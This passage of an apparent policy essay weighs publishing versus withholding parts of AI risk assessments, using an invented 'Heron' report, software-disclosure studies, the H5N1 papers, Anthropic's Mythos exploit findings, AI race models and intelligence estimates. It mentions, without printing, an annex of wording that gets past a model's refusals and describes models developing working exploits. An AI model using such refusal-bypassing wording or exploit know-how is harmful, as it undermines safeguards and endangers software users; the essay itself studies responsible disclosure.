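Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They expected much AI misuse to exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Their conclusion applies only partly to risk assessments, because most of an assessment doesn't give the reader a new ability, as the papers, code and model weights they had in mind can. Much of the worry in 2026 is also about hacking, where flaws can be patched. Their pessimism does seem right for an assessment's biology chapters.

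### An item-by-item test

An author can turn this comparison into a rough test for each item in an assessment:

> Publish the item if D > A × p.

D and A are the benefits to defenders and attackers, measured in harm. D is the harm that publishing would let defenders prevent, and A is the harm that attackers could do with the item. The last term, p, is the chance that, without publication, attackers would not learn the item before defenders have protected themselves.

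D should include only what publishing adds to a private warning. If the company can tell the valve's manufacturer in confidence, the manufacturer will write the patch either way, so the patch doesn't count toward D.

People will disagree about what should count as a reason to lower p. Shevlane and Dafoe would count the attackers' own discoveries and what attackers share with each other. They would not count the prediction that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, because if everyone reasoned like that, everyone would publish. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This objection doesn't apply to an item that is already public, because the author can't make it secret again.

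Here is the test applied to five items from the imaginary Heron report. The numbers are invented and could stand for any measure of harm.

| Item | D | A | p | A × p | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict that risk is low | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| The count of 7 plants in 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.6 | 12 | Yes |
| The unpatched valve flaw | 10 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | No |
| The wording that gets past refusals (Annex B) | 5 | 60 | 0.7 | 42 | No |
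| The method for training the filter (Annex C) | 10 | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | No |

The count is the most debatable item because D and A are both 20. If attackers had no other way to learn the count, p would be 1 and the two sides would be equal.

Suppose the manufacturer now ships a patch. Plants need to know how urgent it is, so D for the valve flaw rises from 10 to 25. Attackers can study the patch to learn what it fixes, so p falls from 0.8 to 0.2. On the first day, when hardly any plants have installed the patch, A is still 100 and the product is 20, so publishing is only slightly better than waiting. Once most plants have installed it, A might be 30 and the product 6, and the company can publish the flaw with much more confidence.

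Now suppose instead that there is no patch, but somebody releases an open-weight model as capable as Heron. This changes several answers:

- Attackers can find out for themselves what such a model can do, so p for the count falls to 0.1 and the case for publishing it becomes overwhelming.
- They can also use the model to search for the valve flaw, so p for the flaw falls to 0.3. Plants can't wait for a patch any more and may have to disconnect their controllers, which raises D to 40. The product is 30, so the company should publish a warning about the flaw even though nobody has fixed it.
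- Few attackers will bother to beat Heron's filter when they can run another model without one. A for Annex C falls to 5, the product is 4.5, and on security grounds the company can publish the method.
- The wording in Annex B becomes less valuable too, but it might still work on other companies' models. If A falls to 10, the product is 7, still more than the 5 that defenders gain, and the wording stays secret.

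Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and a company has a reason to exaggerate the danger of an item that embarrasses it, so an external reviewer could usefully check the estimates. The test also covers only one item at a time, so it doesn't address the mosaic argument.

The test, like Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, covers only security and leaves out the other benefits of openness, such as holding laboratories to account. If the public has a right to know something, an author might reasonably publish it even if it narrowly fails the test. Because publication is irreversible, an author might also hold back an item that narrowly passes.

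### What studies of software flaws found

Economists have measured some of these effects for software flaws. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT, a US centre that issues warnings about flaws, and from the public database SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Flaws were not disclosed at random, so other differences between them may explain part of this, but the result still supports the view that publicity makes slow companies act.

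Attackers respond as well. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied 14 "honeypots", decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost any traffic reaching them was suspicious. The decoys recorded traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The economists checked this traffic for attacks on 328 software flaws, some still secret at the time, and found attempts on only 44.

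In one analysis, which compared flaws before and after publication and used flaws that stayed secret as a control group, publication added 0.74 attacks per machine per day. In another, which controlled for lasting differences between flaws, it added only 0.11. The smaller figure is more believable because almost all of the 0.74 comes from three comparisons in January 2003, each with a standard error of about two attacks a day. The other five comparisons average roughly zero.

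The study also found that the first attack came sooner when a flaw became public with a patch, after an average of 16 days rather than 40. Attackers could probably learn from the patch where the flaw was, and they could count on many users being slow to install it.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared security flaws disclosed to everyone with flaws disclosed more narrowly. After full disclosure, attacks started earlier and reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks didn't change. The effect was larger when people were reporting many flaws at once, which may mean attackers pick times when defenders are busy.

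Lemos, in *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds*, cites a far higher figure from a 2012 academic paper, which reported that attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times after the disclosure of "zero-day" exploits. These exploits target flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. The figure is the extreme case, and such attacks usually start from a very small number.

These studies suggest that publishing a flaw does harm, mostly by making attacks happen sooner, and that the harm is easier to justify when publication gets a vendor to act. They support the software industry's usual practice of telling the vendor first and the public later. But all of them measured the effect of publishing specific flaws, which are data hazards. They don't show what happens when somebody publishes a test score or an overall judgment of risk, and most of an AI assessment consists of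 scores and judgments like these.

### The bird flu papers

The best-known dispute over publishing dangerous biology began in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had separately made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people.

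In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. The journals were willing to consider this if scientists with a legitimate need could still get the details. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work.

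Nobody found a workable way to share the details only with people who needed them. Health officials in countries with bird flu outbreaks wanted to know which genetic changes to look for, but details shared with that many people would probably have leaked. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions in March and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper to the journal. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

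No known attack or outbreak involved the papers. That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the board was right to change its mind, because few people have both the skill and the desire to misuse such a paper.

The redaction would have come late anyway, because Fouchier had described the main result at a conference in September 2011. The idea was already public, so the board could protect only the data. The dispute also shows that partial publication needs a secure way to share the withheld details, which is hard to build during a crisis. An AI company would do well to decide in advance who will receive the details if it finds that its model can help with biological weapons.

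### Claude Mythos

The largest AI case so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability but published an assessment of that ability the same day.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers without security training asked it for a working attack in the evening and had one by morning. In a test on flaws that Firefox's developers had already patched, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous model produced two in several hundred attempts. In Bostrom's terms, these statements are idea hazards. Anthropic also published technical accounts of some patched flaws.

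More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Carlini and colleagues described only a few of these, in general terms and without naming the software. For various flaws and exploits, they published a "hash", a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and check that it is the text Anthropic had in April. They promised to release the details within 135 days of reporting a flaw to whoever maintains the software.

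A hash stops a company from changing its account later, but it doesn't let readers check that account in the meantime or show that the flaw is real. In April, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described Anthropic's approach as largely the kind of responsible disclosure that researchers had wanted for years. Later, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was in effect asking people to "trust us". In June, the security company VulnCheck noted that Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past its standard 90-day deadline, though the April promise had allowed 45 more days.

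Defenders found and fixed many software flaws in the following months, mostly because they had access to the model. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and committed up to $100 million in credits for their use of it (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In May, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Mozilla had fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. None of this required a public assessment. Anthropic says the project also led many other organisations to check their own code with models already on sale, and some of that can fairly be credited to publicity.

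Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, around 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. If Mitra and Ransbotham are right that attackers favour busy periods, that summer would have suited them.

Patches for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain, came much more slowly. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), the company had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers by 22 May and knew of patches for 97, or 6%. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the reports were recent, some may have been false alarms, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in all, so most had not been reported to maintainers. Some maintainers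 had asked the company to slow down.

Keeping a flaw secret gives defenders time, but that helps only if somebody is writing a patch. The publicity that Arora and colleagues found so effective on vendors in the early 2000s would do little for a volunteer who already has more reports than they can handle. The British institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which would put an open equivalent of Mythos between August and November 2026. Mythos was an unusually large advance, so an open equivalent may take longer. Once one exists, attackers will be able to look for the remaining flaws themselves, and secrecy will offer much less protection.

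British and American officials responded to Mythos differently. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model and published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that testing with Mythos had turned up flaws in secret US government systems. The US executive order on classified testing and the reported halt to CAISI's publications came the same month.

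### Whether anyone has traced an attack to an assessment

No documented attack appears to have been traced to a published AI risk assessment. The closest case involves Rejetto HFS, a program for sharing files. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS*, reported in October that attackers were exploiting a critical flaw that Mythos had helped to find. But the attacks followed the disclosure of that flaw, and no assessment of the model's risk was involved. The honeypot study had measured this kind of harm twenty years earlier.

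Later in October, Anthropic went further than it had in April by publishing *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), which details five attacks that an unreleased model had developed against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Three days later, the Japanese outlet TECH+, in *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026), reported no confirmed real-world use of these attacks, but three days is too short a time to tell.

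The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker who decided to try an AI model after reading about a high test score would leave no trace of having read it. Investigators can sometimes match an attack to a published flaw but almost never to a published idea. Companies have also removed the most dangerous passages from the assessments they publish. The record so far is therefore some evidence that assessments edited in this way are fairly safe to publish, but very little evidence about what would happen if a company also published the unpatched flaws and the working methods.

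## What rivals learn from a published assessment

Unlike a criminal, a rival company or foreign government cares less about the wording in Annex B than about how good Heron is and whether it needs to speed up its own work, because it already has engineers and models.

How a rival is likely to respond to an assessment depends a lot on whether it reveals the author's strength, reveals the author's weakness, or describes the rival. The count of 7 plants in 20 reveals the strength of Heron's developer. An admission that a foreign intelligence service could probably steal the model's weights reveals a weakness. American officials describe a rival when they publish tests of a Chinese model.

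### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. The model gives each team a capability, c, picked at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

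> c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The chance that this AI causes a disaster depends on the winner's level of safety:

> 1 − s

When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race. When µ is small, a team can win by cutting corners.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

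Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. How careful they are depends on what they know:

- Neither team knows any capability, even its own. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team cuts corners and the chance of disaster is zero.
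- Each team knows only its own capability. Its best choice is s = c/2, so strong teams are careful and weak teams gamble. The chance of disaster averages 33%.
- Both teams know both capabilities. The leader now has to worry about a rival that can see exactly how much safety it must give up to win. The leader's best choice is to set s equal to the gap between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster averages 42%.

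Suppose in the last case that the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win with a level just under 0.2, and would prefer that small chance of success to losing. The leader is secure only at 0.3, because the rival could then catch up only by dropping to zero, which would make disaster certain.

The averages hide large differences between pairs of teams:

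| Capabilities of the two teams | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 75% | 60% |

Two strong teams become reckless when they learn that they are close, while a leader that learns it is far ahead can be more careful. If capability matters much more, with µ at 10, the average risk is 1.3% when teams know only their own capability and 9.7% when they also know each other's. The risk is higher in the second case because public knowledge is dangerous whenever the teams are close, while private knowledge is dangerous mainly when both teams are weak, which is rare at this µ.

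The model gives some support to secrecy, because publishing assessments moves rivals from knowing only their own capabilities towards knowing each other's, which generally raises the risk. But it can also lower the risk. With e at 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capabilities and 42% when they know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues overstate the result when they write in their summary that danger increases the more teams know, though they discuss the exception later.

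### When more information makes a race safer

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a team's chance of winning depends on its lead, meaning its score minus its rival's:

> chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The parameter m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when m is 1 and about 65% when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the older model.

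Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners is more tempting when a small lead is likely to win. Ignorance of all capabilities is still at least as safe as private knowledge. But public knowledge is now safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive and the rivals are bitter enemies. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, private knowledge becomes the safer of the two at m = 6. Below that, two close rivals who know each other's strength are more careful because cutting corners would gain them little, while weak teams that don't know their rivals' strength keep cutting corners for longer.

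The case of intercontinental missiles in the 1950s shows how secrecy can make a race worse. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. By 1965, the United States had over 1,000. A credible account of Soviet weakness might have slowed the American buildup, though American politicians had other reasons to build missiles.

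The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 publicly showed the Americans that their rival was slightly ahead, and they sped up their own programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race. That comparison is weaker because South Africa was never close to matching the superpowers.

Nobody knows how decisive the race in AI is, so a government can't use these models to decide whether to publish. The models also assume that everybody's capability becomes public at once, whereas a company usually has to decide on its own whether to publish. And they leave out what a rival can learn from a risk assessment about how dangerous the technology is and how to make it safer.

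In one extension of the later model, the loser of the race also runs dangerous tests. Both sides then invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version seems more relevant to AI than a race with one winner, because several AI companies deploy powerful models at once.

### When it makes sense to show strength

A state that reveals a weapon may deter a rival and reassure its allies, but it also gives the rival a chance to prepare a defence. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it and if they doubt that the adversary can counter it.

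*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes two Cold War cases that show why it matters how easily a rival can respond to a disclosure. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. The method of interception was useful but not unique, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their communications. By contrast, the United States reportedly kept quiet about CANOPY WING, a programme to disrupt Soviet military command systems, because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily.

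The same test suggests publishing some parts of an AI assessment and withholding others. A secret flaw in a valve controller is hard to replace and easy to patch, so a government that wanted to use it against a rival would hide it. The government would have less reason to hide a model's general ability to find such flaws, because the rival can't patch everything and will probably build a similar model soon anyway. Anthropic made roughly this division with Mythos, although it did so to protect users rather than to deter anyone.

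Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes a similar point about weapons in a review of Green and Long's article. A navy can show that its missile can hit a ship from a certain distance without revealing the missile's technical details. Holmes adds that secrecy has a military drawback, because forces that never practise openly with a weapon may use it badly.

States may also reveal strength to manipulate a rival. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken discusses disclosures meant to make competitors spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. Green and Long describe a likely American campaign in the 1980s that let the Soviets know that stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. If a government used AI assessments this way, a rival that suspected deception would have little reason to believe even the reassuring scores.

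### Why states hide weakness

Arms control requires each side to know what the other has built. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this need for monitoring is also the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to detect cheating, but if it reveals too much, the monitoring side may prefer to exploit what it has learned by attacking or building more weapons. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring avoids both problems.

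In Iraq, apparently, no level of inspection could prove disarmament without also threatening the regime. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other countries unsure whether Iraq had disarmed, which contributed to the invasion in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could easily count by spying, without inspections.

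The problem is worst where the thing to be monitored is close to other secrets. This is a bad sign for monitoring AI, since the same data centre may serve a commercial chatbot and an intelligence agency. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. To check compliance, a monitor might ask for records of which chips were running and when. Those records could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Better AI would help the monitor detect cheating, but it would also help the monitor infer other secrets from the same records.

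A published risk assessment reveals much less than an inspection, but the chapter on how a company protects its weights could still show a thief where to start. A company that expected this might omit the chapter or make it too vague to be useful. In the race models, by contrast, revealing that an AI system is not very capable can reassure rivals, provided the capability gap is large.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

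Most of what the US testing unit has published about specific models in 2026 describes a rival. On 1 May, before the reported halt, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it is harder to accuse it of choosing tests that made DeepSeek look bad. Independent assessments like this can correct a rival's boasts. Nobody publicly corrected Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles in time.

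The joint report on Kimi K3 and CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, both appeared after officials reportedly ordered the halt in June. CAISI (2026), which released its findings on 17 July, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of an American model from December 2025, and its hacking abilities matched those of one from February 2026. According to the full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit.

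The report on Kimi K3 came six days later. UK AISI and CAISI found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within days, so defenders had little time to prepare.

NIST's list of the unit's publications also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights to allow safety testing, because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

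These publications are hard to reconcile with the Associated Press story, carried by ABC News on 8 November, that the unit "has stopped publishing its research". Most likely, officials stopped reports on American models in June but let those on Chinese models continue for a time. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described the order as covering reports on "leading AI models". According to NIST, the administration's AI Action Plan directs the unit to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The AP's statement may therefore be right about the autumn but not the summer. Even for the autumn it needs qualifying, because the unit has issued draft guidance on measuring uplift under its new name, with comments due by February 2027.

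The halt may also have changed less than it seemed. The model assessments on NIST's list since the unit took the name CAISI in June 2025 all appear to concern Chinese models. In late 2024, its predecessor and the British institute had published a joint test of an American model. Khanna's complaint about missing findings on censorship still stands, because the GLM-5.2 report covers capabilities, security and safeguards but not censorship.

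Assessing a rival's model can also reveal how capable one's own models are. The GLM-5.2 report compares the model with American ones, which CAISI tested with some of their safeguards switched off. On a test of exploit development, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. On a set of advanced school mathematics problems, both scored about 99%. Z.ai's engineers could learn from these scores where they were behind and where they had caught up. Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, anyone could also check many of CAISI's results about it.

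### Two earlier public accounts of a rival

In 1981, the US Defense Department published *Soviet Military Power*, a booklet based on intelligence about Soviet forces, and it released new editions for about a decade. The booklets relied heavily on paintings of Soviet weapons, partly because satellite photographs would have shown the Soviets how much detail American satellites could capture.

The booklets also helped the Reagan administration argue for higher military spending, so they stressed a relentless Soviet build-up. The CIA, however, told Congress in 1983 that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since the mid-1970s. Some editions suggested that lasers at a Soviet test site might threaten satellites, but American scientists and members of Congress who visited in 1989 found them far too weak to do so. The Soviet military replied to the first edition with its own booklet about American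 forces, and ordinary readers had little way to check either one.

CAISI's reports are easier to check, but the government may have a similar interest in their conclusions. In August 2026, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that US agencies had considered an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models. Officials who wanted such an advisory would welcome a report on those models' weaknesses. CAISI's findings may still be right, and its GLM-5.2 report found that the model resisted some attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models did. But a unit that publishes only on foreign models can't show that it would be equally frank about American ones.

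From late 2021 until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials released intelligence about Russia, including estimates of troop numbers and warnings of plans to stage a fake attack as a pretext for war. They mostly withheld the evidence to protect their sources. When a reporter asked a State Department spokesman for proof of one alleged plot, the spokesman could offer only the government's word.

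The disclosures didn't deter Russia from invading Ukraine. They probably made Russian pretexts less believable and helped allies agree on sanctions quickly, though the invasion itself did much to persuade the allies. The warnings were right about what Russia intended, but American officials were much less accurate about what its army could do, and many privately expected Kyiv to fall within days. AI tests mostly measure capability, so a rival's high score is weak evidence of how the rival intends to use the model.

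### Published figures as a basis for agreed limits

Rivals that want to slow down together need evidence that the others are slowing down too. The race models mostly leave this out, because the teams in them can't make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information can do more good where agreements are possible, since each side can make its restraint depend on the other's.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity as the yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a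 model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. If a model gave the correct next word a probability of 1/2 and the correct word after that 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing each time between four equally likely words.

Perplexity is attractive because a single number reveals little about how a company trained its model. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well.

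Z.ai's latest model illustrates the objection. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training. Its hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected, and its scores on exploitation tests more than doubled. A limit on the base model's perplexity would have treated the two versions as equally capable.

A broader set of tests would catch more of this, but companies would have to reveal more to their competitors or trust somebody else to run the tests. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by all parties could keep sensitive methods secret and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. The parties would still have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They had other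 disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Chinese companies are only months behind, and they could catch up while American companies waited at a limit. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse a possible bargain in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. An AI version would require American companies to give their rivals useful knowledge as well as test scores, the outcome supporters of secrecy most want to avoid.

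## Whether publication distorts the assessment: National Intelligence Estimates

Attackers and rivals react to an assessment after it is published, but the prospect of publication may also change what analysts write. US National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) offer unusually good evidence on this because anyone can now compare parts of some secret estimates with what officials told the public at the time.

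### How the agencies write an estimate

An NIE usually begins with a request from a senior official or from Congress. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a group of senior analysts who work across the intelligence agencies, decides which questions to address, and one or more analysts write a draft. Representatives of the agencies then review the draft together line by line, a step called coordination. The heads of the agencies approve the final text. The NIC's *Iran* (2007) says the process normally takes at least several months.

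Coordination doesn't always produce agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains that the law requires an estimate to include dissenting views whenever the council considers it appropriate, so an agency that disagrees can have its objection printed under its own name.

Analysts express likelihood and confidence separately. "Likely" means the chance is better than even. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence, and a high-confidence judgment can still be wrong. An analyst with two unreliable reports might judge an event likely, but with low confidence.

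The agencies rarely publish even the key judgments. According to an official October 2007 count cited in Government Executive's *Keeping Secrets* (2008), they had released only a handful of key judgments from hundreds of NIEs.

### Iraq, October 2002

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to debate a war against Iraq, several senators asked for an estimate of the country's weapons of mass destruction. Analysts finished the estimate, dated 1 October, in three weeks. The CIA released a white paper to the public, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), on 4 October. Congress voted to authorise the war a week later.

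A CIA analyst began drafting the white paper in May, after a request from the White House, although it looked like a summary of the estimate. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados points to a draft from July, two months before the senators asked for an estimate. Officials later decided the draft's summary was weak and replaced it with extracts from the estimate's key judgments.

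The White House released most of the original key judgments, the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), in July 2003. The two texts are close enough to compare phrase by phrase:

| Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four chemical agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents" |
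| "Although we have little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, Saddam probably has 100 to 500 tons | Saddam "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Iraq's new drone is "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent", but the Air Force's intelligence director disagrees that this is its main purpose | "Most analysts" believe the drone is probably for this purpose |

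The white paper also obscured a dispute about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, thought they probably weren't. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with Energy and doubted that Iraq had restarted a coherent nuclear weapons programme. The white paper left out this broader doubt and attributed the objection about the tubes only to "some" specialists.

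After a sentence about Iraq's ability to deliver biological weapons, the white paper added the possibility that Iraq could use them against the US homeland. In the classified text, analysts had tied such attacks mainly to Saddam Hussein fearing for his regime's survival, and they had low confidence in their judgment about whether he would attempt them.

The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated these differences in 2004. One official told its staff that he had removed the word "we" for reasons of style, because nobody knew which agency's name would appear on the paper. That might explain why "we assess" was missing, but not why the paper left out the admission that the analysts knew little about the stockpile. A 1998 white paper on the same subject had expressed doubt with words such as "apparently".

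Other officials said that they didn't name dissenting agencies in public documents because naming them could tip Iraq off to a believable cover story. That worry is reasonable in general, but it is a poor explanation here, because the white paper stated that some American specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons and left out only who those specialists were. The committee concluded that by removing the caveats, the intelligence agencies had "misrepresented their judgments to the public".

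The committee's vice chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, said that the changes all made Iraq seem more dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Neither the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, nor the NIC's acting chairman could say who had added the phrase about the homeland. Not every edit exaggerated, since the white paper's figure for the chemical stockpile fairly summarized the range. But careless editing alone would probably have produced some errors that made Iraq seem less dangerous.

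Officials released more of the estimate when pressed. In answer to a request, Tenet (2002) wrote to the committee's chairman on 7 October and disclosed the judgment that Iraq was for now refraining from terrorist attacks on the United States. The July 2003 release, four months after the invasion began, followed leaks of passages that supported the case for war, according to Dawn's *US intelligence discontinues publication of reports*. A year later, the National Security Archive (2004), a research group, asked for the whole estimate and received 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text.

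### Terrorism, April to September 2006

In April 2006, the agencies completed a secret estimate called *Trends in Global Terrorism*. In September, less than two months before congressional elections, newspapers reported that it concluded that the Iraq war had worsened the terrorist threat. The Bush administration released the key judgments within days.

The released text largely confirmed the reports. Analysts had written that the war had become a "cause celebre" for jihadists and was winning them supporters. They had also described developments that might weaken the movement, such as more responsive governments in Muslim countries or a visible jihadist failure in Iraq. The administration could cite these judgments in its own defence. The detailed analysis behind both sets of judgments stayed secret.

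The estimate had been secret for five months, so whoever leaked it could choose which part the public heard first. Officials then chose how much to release in reply. Voters could not check either selection against the full estimate. It is also hard to predict whom a leak will help, since the leaks before the July 2003 release had helped the administration.

### Iran, December 2007

By autumn 2007, officials had released key judgments from three estimates that year. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, wanted to stop this from becoming normal. On 24 October he issued guidance that key judgments should not be declassified, that analysts should not write with release in mind, and that the risk of a leak did not justify publication (Federation of American Scientists, *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates*, 2007). Less than six weeks later, President George W.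 Bush ordered the release of key judgments on Iran's nuclear programme.

According to *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a June 2007 draft essentially repeated the agencies' 2005 view that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. New intelligence then arrived, and analysts spent months checking whether it was a deception. When the agency heads met on 27 November, they decided not to publish the estimate. They also opened it with its most surprising finding, that Tehran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in 2003, because their own rules required them to draw attention to a change of view.

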